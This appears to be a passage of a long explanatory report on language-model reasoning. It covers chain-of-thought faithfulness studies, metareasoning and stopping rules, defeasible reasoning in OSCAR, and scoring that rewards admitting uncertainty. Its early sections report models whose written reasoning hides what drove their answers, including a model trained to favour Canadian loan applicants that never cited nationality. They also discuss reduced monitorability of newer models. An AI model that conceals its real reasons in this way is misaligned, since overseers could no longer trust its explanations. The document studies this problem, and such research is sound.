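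A reasoning model usually writes a separate answer for the user after its chain of thought, and this answer often omits the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. A keyword appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither text in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, used the keywords in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. Keywords are a crude measure because some, such as "source" and "evaluation", can appear in an answer for reasons unrelated to the hint.

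Results for these models may not hold for newer ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it on standard test questions, partly by comparing a model's answers to opposite questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it argues differently each time, at least one argument probably didn't produce the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

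### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's answer comes from more calculations than any short text could describe. If the text leaves out the hint, the reasons it does give may still have played a part in the answer.

Researchers ran a hint test on three small models. The test classified at least 80 per cent of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots, which changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings and 60 per cent in one. The text had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

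They also had each model answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B acknowledged the hint was close to 0.9. They take the rise in this probability with more responses as evidence that single responses were often merely incomplete. But a model that has a one-in-eight chance of acknowledging the hint in each independent response would also reach 1 − (7/8)^16 ≈ 0.88. Users normally see one response, so the single-response rate matters more to them.

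A better argument comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has directly from the effect it has through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava recorded the probability, p, that a model gave to the hinted option after different combinations of question and reasoning:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

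"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with the plain question and original reasoning. If the researcher adds only the hint, the probability rises to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. If she instead swaps in only the hinted reasoning, it rises to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. This counts against the view that such reasoning is always added to an already settled answer without affecting it. But in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, reasoning written after the model saw a hidden answer label made the hinted option less likely.

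Reasoning can help to produce an answer and still mislead the reader. Suppose a hint that favours B leads a model to write only the arguments for B, and those arguments lead it to answer B. The arguments helped cause the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the model would have argued for C if the hint had favoured C. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't prove the written reasons played no part. But the hint may be the most important cause for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

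### Loans for Canadians

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, describes an omission of this kind in a model that the researchers had trained themselves. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small chat model, descriptions of applicants for a $5,000 loan. They told it to judge whether each applicant was likely to repay, write out its reasoning, and then recommend approval or rejection. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It also got smaller rewards for using the right format, but none for the quality of its reasoning.

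After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule and followed it for about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applicants. But it never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of its responses, about the same as before training, and usually only in a summary of the application.

The researchers compared the model's justifications for two applications that differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both described a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090 a year. For the Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and cited his stable job. For the American, it wrote that the shortfall could indicate financial strain and that he might soon retire. Either response might convince someone who read it alone, but together they show that the model applied different standards.

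The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning affected the decision. They took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning the same, and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations didn't change. Nationality therefore affected the recommendations mostly through the reasoning, by influencing how the model described an applicant's finances.

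Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes some of the time, which may be why the model never stated the rule. A model that never writes that Canadians should get loans can't be rewarded for writing it, but a model that sometimes calls a shortfall minor can be rewarded for doing so when the applicant is Canadian.

The researchers found some support for this when they rewarded decisions based on other attributes, such as age, gender, occupation or income after expenses. After training, the model usually cited an attribute more often if citing it had tended to go with the rewarded answer before training, and less often if it had tended to go with the wrong one. The changes were small, and the model seldom gave the deciding attribute as its reason, except when that attribute was income after expenses.

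The study tested only one small model. Its developers had already trained it to behave acceptably, which may have made it less likely to cite nationality or gender openly. The rules were also so simple that the model didn't need to work through them in writing. A strategy with many steps might be harder to carry out without describing it.

### Predicting a switch before the reasoning starts

If a hint affects a model before it starts writing, the model's internal activations may show signs of this. Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for such signs in three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using four sets of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and algebra. They hinted at an option by saying that an expert favoured it, presenting it as the model's own earlier answer, or putting it in a label marked as the correct choice.

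They recorded each model's internal numbers and used them to train probes, which are small classifiers, to separate responses where the model switched to the hinted option from those where it didn't. They tested the probes on new questions. For the expert and label hints, they also excluded responses that mentioned the hint.

The probes used only numbers recorded before the model wrote any reasoning. On average, they rated a response with a switch above a response without one 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The average depended on the model, the questions and the kind of hint.

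When the model had given the hinted answer, the harder problem was telling whether it would have done so without the hint. On this task, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the complete chain of thought. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples from the same model, while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the task.

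Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with the expert hint, a probe at one stage of the model's processing was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. By the middle, its accuracy had fallen close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it rose to 95 per cent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even if the text never mentions it.

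This U-shaped pattern doesn't show when the hint affected the answer. A model can draw on the whole prompt each time it writes a new word, so the hint may still matter in the middle even if the probe can't find it there. The hint may also have influenced the early steps, which then led to the later ones. High probe accuracy at the end doesn't mean that the model used the hint, because probes could also identify the hinted option when the model had rejected it.

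The early predictions don't prove that the model had already chosen its answer either. The probe might have detected that the model was unsure, which would make it easier for a hint to change its answer. The models did follow hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could alter the internal numbers that the probe relies on and see whether the model stops following the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave that experiment to future work.

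Other researchers are trying to find where the reasoning goes wrong. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal numbers into words at each step of its reasoning, then train a classifier on those descriptions to detect unfaithfulness.

### How people explain their own choices

People also give mistaken accounts of their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said it had not.

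In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that his hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a different hint, which he had found to be useless, and all of them said that it had helped and the swinging cord had not.

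Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people infer the causes of their judgements from ideas about what would plausibly cause them, rather than observing the causes directly. This would explain why outsiders make the same mistakes as participants in an experiment. For example, people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, but participants in experiments on this denied that the others had affected them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

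Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They accept that people can correctly report their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that introspection concerns the process of deciding, not what caused that process. A shopper might know that she chose the last pair because it felt softest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

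The loan model's reasoning was incomplete in much the same way, and it gave reasons that a human loan officer might plausibly give. But unlike the shoppers, who explained their choices afterwards, the model wrote its reasoning first and then largely followed it, so its chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments exposes a gap in the hint tests. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some answers, the students who reported an effect outnumbered those the pairs could have influenced by more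 than two to one.

A model that credited every hint, even those that hadn't affected it, would score 100 per cent on Young's test, because the test counts only answers that changed. Researchers could check for this by also giving hints that match the answer the model chose without one. If the model often wrote that it had relied on these hints, its acknowledgements in other cases would be much weaker evidence that it was reporting its real reasons.

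## How should an agent decide how long to think?

A language model's written reasoning often helps produce its answer, even if it leaves out something important. But reasoning takes time and money, for models as for people, and any agent eventually has to stop and answer. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, including when to stop. Its central idea is that a step of thinking is an action like any other, so an agent should take it only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and money it requires.

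### What one more step is worth

Suppose Maya wants to sell an old camera. A shop has offered her £50. An auction would bring her £100 if the camera is a rare model and nothing if it isn't, and her credence that it is rare is 0.4. The auction's expected payoff is £40, so if she has to decide now, she should sell to the shop.

She could first work through some clues, such as the serial number. This check gives the right result 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the camera is rare, so the probability of a favourable result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A favourable result would raise her credence to 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.727, and the auction would then be worth £72.70. An unfavourable result would lower her credence to about 0.143, and she would take the shop's £50. If she does the check and acts on the result, her expected payoff is:

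0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 50 ≈ 60

The value of computation (VOC) is the expected value of the best choice after a step of thinking, minus the value of the best choice now, minus the cost of the step:

VOC(c) = E[max EU(a) after c] − max EU(a) now − cost(c)

If the check takes £3 worth of Maya's time, its value is 60 − 50 − 3 = £7, so she should do it. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces this measure to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Horvitz had already separated the value of knowing more about the problem from the loss caused by waiting to find out.

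Maya's expected credence that the camera is rare after the check is 0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.4, the same as before. The check is valuable only because it might change her choice. If the shop had offered £80, she would sell to the shop even after a favourable result, so the check would be worth nothing.

Suppose she can do one more check, using different clues. If the first result was favourable, a second favourable result raises her credence to 0.914, while an unfavourable one lowers it back to 0.4 and she sells to the shop. The second check raises her expected payoff from £72.70 to £76.40, a gain of about £3.60, so it is just worth its cost of £3. If the first result was unfavourable, even a favourable second result would only bring her credence back to 0.4. She would sell to the shop either way, so the second check is worth nothing.

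Maya should therefore check once, and check again only after good news. This leaves her with £57.30 on average after costs. She would have £50 if she never checked, £57 if she always checked once, and £55.60 if she always checked twice.

Maya examines good news more closely than bad, checking it again because only good news would lead her to give up a guaranteed £50. Someone watching might suspect bias, but she gives each result its proper weight, so her credences are right at every stage.

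### Looking more than one step ahead

An agent that values each check as if it were the last can stop too early. Suppose a check costs only £1, Maya can do up to three, and the first result is unfavourable. A second check can't change her choice by itself, so if she looks only one step ahead, she will stop. But there is a 29 per cent chance that a second check would return her credence to 0.4, and a third would then be worth £10, as the first was. Doing a second check, and a third if the second is favourable, has an expected benefit of 0.286 × 10 = £2.86 and an expected cost of 1 + 0.286 = £1.29, so she should carry on.

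In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) call the one-step rule myopic and explain that it tends to stop too early because changing one's mind about what to do often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best policy does too. If the rule would stop now and in every state that further thinking could lead to, then stopping is right. Maya's case doesn't meet this condition because the rule would recommend checking again after a favourable second check.

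An alternative is to treat thinking as a series of decisions. The state is everything the agent's computations have revealed so far. In each state, the agent either performs another computation, which carries a penalty, or stops and takes the option that looks best. The value of a state is the most the agent can expect from it after subtracting the penalties for any further thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) accordingly defines the value of computation as the expected improvement from performing one computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the penalties for all the computations.

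This approach doesn't set a fixed limit on how long to think. Suppose Maya can do any number of independent checks at £3 each. A good result followed by a bad one, which has a probability of 0.16, puts her back where she started. She can't recover what she has already spent, so she should check again. About 4 times in 1,000, this happens three times in a row and she does a seventh check. She has then spent £21, although knowing the truth from the start would have raised her expected payoff by only £20, from £50 to £70.

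However, Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For Maya, this limit is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 checks, but she would average about 1.7.

An agent also has to decide what to think about, and this depends on its alternatives. In an example from Hay and colleagues, here with the numbers multiplied by 100, option A is worth either −150 or 150 and option B is worth either 25 or 175, with equal chances. Finding out the value of A or B reduces the agent's payoff by 20. If a third option is known to be worth 0, the agent should investigate A first, because learning B's value wouldn't change its choice: it would pick B either way. If the third option is known to be worth 100, the agent should investigate B first, because it could switch to the third option if B turned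 out to be worth only 25. So an agent can't rank its possible thoughts by considering each option separately.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help in practice. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that it performed poorly in experiments because each prediction about future thinking was an approximation and the errors built up. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the one-step assumption even though they considered it "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used a standard search method, while examining far fewer positions.

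Metareasoning itself takes computation, so the regress that Good's proposal faces is also a practical problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a good reasoner may do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it could have found the same solution with less computation by working directly on the problem. A little metareasoning can work better than either. One way to limit the computation it needs, which Russell and Subramanian credit to Russell and Wefald, is to do part of the work in advance so that the program can quickly estimate the effect of each computation.

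### Answers that improve with time

Maya can stop whenever she likes because she always has a best option so far. A chess program that chooses a move only after searching the whole game can't do this. An anytime algorithm generally produces better results the longer it runs. An interruptible one finds a rough answer quickly, keeps improving it, and can return its best answer so far at any moment. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, considers this ability essential in areas such as real-time diagnosis and mobile robots, where computing the best answer takes too long or costs too much. Other anytime algorithms need to know the deadline in advance, and may have nothing useful to return if they are stopped early.

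Horvitz gives the example of a program in an intensive care unit that has to estimate how likely a patient is to have a certain condition. It could run random simulations on a full model of the illness, or use a simpler model that leaves out less important connections. The simpler model gives better estimates early on, and the simulations give better ones later. Horvitz shows this with curves; the numbers here are invented. Suppose that, if waiting did no harm, the full model's estimate would be worth 30, 60, 90 and 95 after one, two, three and four minutes, and the simpler model's 50, 60, 65 and 66. The table shows what the estimates are worth if each minute's delay reduces their value by 10 per cent (a stable patient) or 50 per cent (a patient who is short of oxygen).

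| Minutes | Full model, stable | Simpler model, stable | Full model, urgent | Simpler model, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 45 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 49 | 49 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 66 | 47 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 62 | 43 | 6 | 4 |

The program should run the full model for three minutes for the stable patient, but use the simpler model and stop after one minute for the urgent patient. The probabilities and methods are the same in both cases, so to decide when to stop, an agent needs to know how much harm a delay would do as well as how quickly its estimates improve. Horvitz adds that when time is very short, a stored default may be better than anything the program could compute.

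### Do reasoning models think for too long?

A reasoning model resembles an interruptible algorithm, since a researcher can cut off its chain of thought at any point and ask for an answer. But more thinking can make its answers worse, because it may find the right answer and then switch to a wrong one. By contrast, if Maya's checks were free, they couldn't lower her expected payoff, because she updates correctly and can always keep her original choice. Researchers use "overthinking" both for thinking that makes a model's answer worse and for thinking that merely wastes tokens.

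Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied how the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought relates to their accuracy. They sampled 50 chains for each of 30 problems from a difficult mathematics competition and sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length. For several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell, as did the average over all 30. They also had the model multiply numbers. It always succeeded with numbers of up to 6 digits, whatever the length of the chain, and almost always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits. With numbers of 7 to 11 digits, accuracy again rose and then fell as the chains got longer.

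Marjanović and colleagues conclude that each problem has a "sweet spot" for the length of reasoning, and they found signs of one in Qwen3 and gpt-oss too. Whether stopping a long chain sooner would help depends on why it is long. They suggest that a model may take a wrong turn early and keep trying until it gives up. The chain is then long because the model is failing, and cutting it short would not produce the right answer. They also suggest that the model sometimes finds the right answer and wrongly rejects it, in which case stopping earlier would have helped.

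Researchers can separate these explanations by following the same chain over time. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, interrupted chains every 512 tokens, recorded the answer the model would have given, and let the original chain continue. They point out that a graph of accuracy against thinking time can mislead when it includes only the chains still running. Suppose three chains out of four have the right answer, and then two of those three finish. Accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75 to 50 per cent, although no answer has changed.

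In a small model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. It fell because chains that had finished, most of them correct, dropped out of the average. Their departure lowered it by 16.8 points, while the chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points. Six models from three families showed the same pattern.

Zhou and colleagues did find that thinking longer sometimes does harm. They took 379 cases in which the small model had a correct answer and generated four new continuations from each. Continuing to think lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 cases, so the losses came from the other 31.

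*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found more harm when it forced models to keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever they tried to finish early. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers to right ones, and on easier problems this happened after fewer tokens. This is a good reason not to force a model to continue, but it doesn't show that models think for too long when they choose when to stop.

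Some models may instead think too fast. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a task that involves discovering new combinations of elements. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance, but it did worse and tried more new combinations that failed than OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model.

### How much could better stopping gain?

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, estimated how much a perfect stopping method could gain. They gave six models 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 chains of thought for each question. They cut each chain roughly every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers from each cut point. On average, 64.3 per cent of the thinking came after a chain had first reached its highest measured accuracy, and accuracy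 at the end was 9.03 points below that peak.

They then calculated the best possible results for methods that decide at different times. Full thinking had an accuracy of 72.3 per cent.

| What the method decides | Share of full thinking budget needed to match its accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting: think fully or not at all | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Before starting: a token limit for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
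| During each chain: when to stop | 14.2% | about 81% |

The flexible methods do better because they can adapt to how each chain is going. But these results assume ideal choices, made knowing how accurate the answers at each point turned out to be. When Guan and colleagues adapted one published method of each kind, all three fell short of the ideal.

The ideal figures are probably too high as well, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. Suppose a chain's true accuracy is 70 per cent at each of 30 points. If accuracy is measured from 16 answers at each point, the highest of the 30 measurements would be about 91 per cent on average. Continuing past that point would seem to lower accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though the true accuracy had not changed. The distortion is smaller if the answers from a given point are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

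The two studies have similar results where they overlap. For the same model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions from the same mathematics test, perfect stopping gained 2.5 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiments and 2.8 points in Guan and colleagues'. The average loss in Guan and colleagues' study is higher mainly because of science and programming questions. The loss reached 17 points on graduate-level science questions, but these are multiple choice, so a model can pick the right letter by luck before it finishes reasoning.

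Zhou and colleagues also tested stopping rules that a developer could actually use:

| Rule | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Tokens | Accuracy, 7B model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the full budget | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Perfect stopping | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Stop if a learned program predicts that the answer is getting worse | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Stop when successive answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

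Perfect stopping saved 39 per cent of the tokens. Of the 44 usable versions tested on the smaller model, every one that saved tokens lowered accuracy, by 0.9 to 45.5 points.

Developers can still save many tokens on easy questions. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,388 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems, and that they could cut its output nearly in half without much loss of accuracy. They had to impose the limit from outside because the model struggled to follow one stated in the prompt. The models in these studies are much weaker than the leading models of October 2026, so the savings may not be the same size for newer models.

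### What stopping rules leave out

Zhou and colleagues express the value of continuing a chain as:

P(correct if it finishes) − P(correct if it stops now) − λ × expected tokens

Here λ is the gain in accuracy needed to justify one more token. The formula gives the value of computation for a model that will either stop or run to the end. A program trained to predict whether a chain will end correctly estimates only the first term. Suppose two chains each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly, but the current answer is 75 per cent likely to be right in the first and 25 per cent likely in the second. The model should stop the first chain and continue the second.

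Looking only at the current answer can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues took 90 reasoning chains that already had the right answer and inserted a sentence that falsely reported an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2 per cent of the time when they stopped it immediately, but 93.6 per cent of the time when they let it continue, almost as often as without the false correction.

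Many methods stop a model's thinking when its confidence reaches a threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold, which saves tokens by making the model give up on problems it seems unable to solve. But confidence thresholds don't depend on whether more thinking could change the decision. Suppose Maya refuses to choose the auction until she is 95 per cent sure the camera is rare. After two favourable checks, her credence is 0.914, so she pays £3 for a third. Even an unfavourable result would leave her credence at 0.727, and the auction would still be the better choice.

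The experiments also treat every right answer as equally valuable. Guan and colleagues look for the highest accuracy within an average token limit, which roughly amounts to setting the same price per token for every question. *When More Thinking Hurts* measures the gain in accuracy from each extra 500 tokens, without subtracting a cost. Suppose 5,000 more tokens cost 5p. If a right answer is worth £2, the extra tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. If it is worth £200, the threshold is 0.025 points. A model that thinks equally long about both questions is therefore thinking too little about one or too much about the other, unless it has nothing more to gain from either.

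### Spending money and other people's time

Besides thinking, an AI agent can run a program, pay for a search or ask someone for help, and each of these uses resources. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, weighs the benefits of reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results against the resources each one takes.

Suppose Maya has an AI agent sell the camera, and the agent can ask an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. Asking the expert would raise the expected payoff to 0.38 × 100 + 0.59 × 50 = £67.50, a gain of £17.50. If the question takes up £12 worth of the expert's time, the net gain is £5.50, so the agent should start with the £3 check, which has a net gain of £7. If the expert isn't busy and her time costs only £5, the agent should ask her first. The agent therefore needs to know how busy she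 is as well as how reliable she is, because if it treats her time as free, it will ask her about everything.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* lists runaway resource consumption as a recurring failure of deployed agents. It argues that operating systems lack the concepts to prevent this, because they can limit how much a program uses but can't represent what it is worth to keep the program running. A spending limit would stop Maya's agent from paying for 100 checks, but not from paying for a second one after bad news.

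Gathering information can also change the situation. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* notes that an agent may have to act on its surroundings to observe them, and that a tool may take actions as well as return information. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the shop withdraws its offer while Maya's agent does its first check. If it does, she has only the auction, with an expected payoff of £40. The expected payoff with the check falls from £60 to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = £56, so the value of the check falls from £7 to £3.

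## What can designers do to make an agent's beliefs better grounded?

An agent can stop thinking at the right moment and still rely on bad evidence. Suppose Maya's AI agent concludes from the serial number that her camera is rare, and tells an auction house, an insurer and a buyer. A week later, it learns that forgers have been copying serial numbers of this kind. To put things right, the agent needs a record of which beliefs depended on which evidence, which the mushroom-naming network lacked.

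### A program that records its reasons

Pollock designed OSCAR to keep such a record. OSCAR reasons defeasibly, meaning it accepts conclusions that its reasons support but do not guarantee, and withdraws them if it finds a problem with that support. Pollock's favourite example is an object that looks red. Its appearance is a good reason to believe that it is red, but someone who learns that a red light is shining on it should give up that belief, even though the object looks just as red as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces this kind of example to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm.

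The red light is what Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls an undercutting defeater. It means that looking red is no longer good evidence of being red, but it gives no reason to think that the object is some other colour. A trustworthy friend's statement that the object is blue is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think that the object is not red. An agent that confused the two would infer from the red light that the object is not red, when it may well be.

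OSCAR stores its reasoning as an inference graph, which links each conclusion to the reasons for it and to anything that defeats those reasons. Suppose a robot running OSCAR sorts vases in a museum. It sees a vase that looks red, infers that the vase is red, and concludes from this that it belongs on the red shelf. An attendant then says that the lamp above the vase is red. The robot still believes that the vase looks red but withdraws the other two beliefs. If it later learns that the attendant is colour-blind, it no longer has good reason to believe him about the lamp, so it restores both conclusions. It does not need to look at the vase again, because the graph records what each conclusion depended on.

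Sometimes arguments defeat each other, as when Jones says it is raining and Smith says it is not. OSCAR then accepts neither conclusion. In *OSCAR*, Pollock applies the same treatment to a fair lottery with a million tickets. Any given ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, which is a reason to conclude that it will lose. But one ticket must win, so the same reasoning about all the other tickets implies that this one will win. Because OSCAR has arguments for both conclusions, it does not conclude that any particular ticket will lose, though it can still conclude that each is very unlikely to win.

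### Why OSCAR was hard to scale

Pollock reports that on 212 test problems in pure logic, OSCAR was on average 40 times faster than Otter, one of the most successful theorem provers of the time. OSCAR's difficulties came from the requirements of defeasible reasoning.

OSCAR's search for defeaters never ends. In a logical language rich enough to express general facts about the world, no method can always determine whether an argument for a given conclusion exists, so OSCAR can't establish that nothing defeats a belief. It has to act on the conclusions that have survived so far, and it may have to withdraw one after further reasoning even if it has learned nothing new.

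The number of possible conclusions is also unlimited. From P and Q, a reasoner may infer "P and Q", and if it did this automatically, it would go on combining its beliefs forever. OSCAR avoids this by working backwards from questions the agent needs to answer, and combines beliefs only when needed to answer them. This made planning possible, but Pollock describes the planner he built this way as "not particularly impressive".

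Designers also have to write the reasons and defeaters. Red light is an obvious case where colours look wrong, but they also look wrong in fog, through tinted glass and at dusk. A designer has to provide for these cases or give the agent a way to discover them. Pollock found that getting the undercutting defeaters right was often the hardest part of analysing a kind of reasoning.

Pollock had to keep revising even the rules for settling conflicts. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, describe a case that troubled him. Albert says that the suspect hit the victim, and Donald says that he did not. If Albert and Bob each call the other unreliable, Pollock's 1995 rules leave the question open. But if Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable, and Carole calls Albert unreliable, then under the same rules the agent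 should believe Donald, although nobody has said anything new about Donald. Pollock thought this was wrong and revised the rules in 2009. He was also unsure whether OSCAR handled reasons of different strengths correctly.

A language model learns from text, so it needs no such hand-written rules. A designer could ask it to write out an inference graph, but the graph would help only if the model's beliefs depended on it. OSCAR's beliefs do, because it reasons by building the graph. A language model's beliefs may not depend on the reasons it writes down. The model that learned to approve loans for Canadians, for example, did not mention nationality in its reasons.

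### Rewarding "I don't know"

A more modest aim is to get a model to answer "I don't know" when it has no good reason for an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, argues that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that work this way, including GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and SWE-bench, a software repair test.

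Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. For the other 40, one model outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. The usual grading, which gives one point per correct answer, ranks the guesser first by 70 points to 60. If graders also deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 70 − 90 = −20.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence target, t, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. A model that has a probability p of being right then expects this score if it answers:

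p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so the score is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. For a target of 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a target of two thirds). With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 if it answers. A model that is 60 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know.

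The target has to appear in the instructions, because otherwise a model cannot adjust its caution to match. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to established tests such as SWE-bench. Other researchers had mostly put penalties into special tests for hallucination (confident falsehoods), so the well-known tests still penalise doubt.

Changing the scoring rule does not by itself make a model's confidence trustworthy. In the audit of answers from supplied material, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82 per cent of the time, but nearly all its confidence ratings were between 90 and 100. Under a confidence target of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, so if the model had answered every question it would have averaged 0.82 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.80 points. This penalty would expose the overconfidence, but developers would still have to train the model to correct it.

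Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already tried a similar idea in training. Their models reason, give an answer, and then state a confidence, q. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, less the squared error of q, which is a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and comes to:

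p − p(1 − p) = p²

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time earns an average reward of 0.64 if it reports a confidence of 0.8, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 if it reports complete certainty. When a model accurately reports its probability p of being right, its average reward is p², so it also does best to give the answer it rates most likely. The squared error alone would not ensure this, because a model could give an answer that was certain to be wrong, report zero confidence and get a perfect score.

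Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved both accuracy and calibration. Rewarding correctness alone often makes calibration worse and wrong answers more common on other kinds of question. When a model had answered the same question several times, they could also use its stated confidence to weight the answers. But the reward depends only on whether an answer was right and how confident the model was, not on why it was confident.

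### Keeping beliefs separate from stakes

Penalizing wrong answers raises the stakes, which should affect an agent's actions but not its beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that stakes often change the probabilities small language models give, and they trained six models to reduce this effect.

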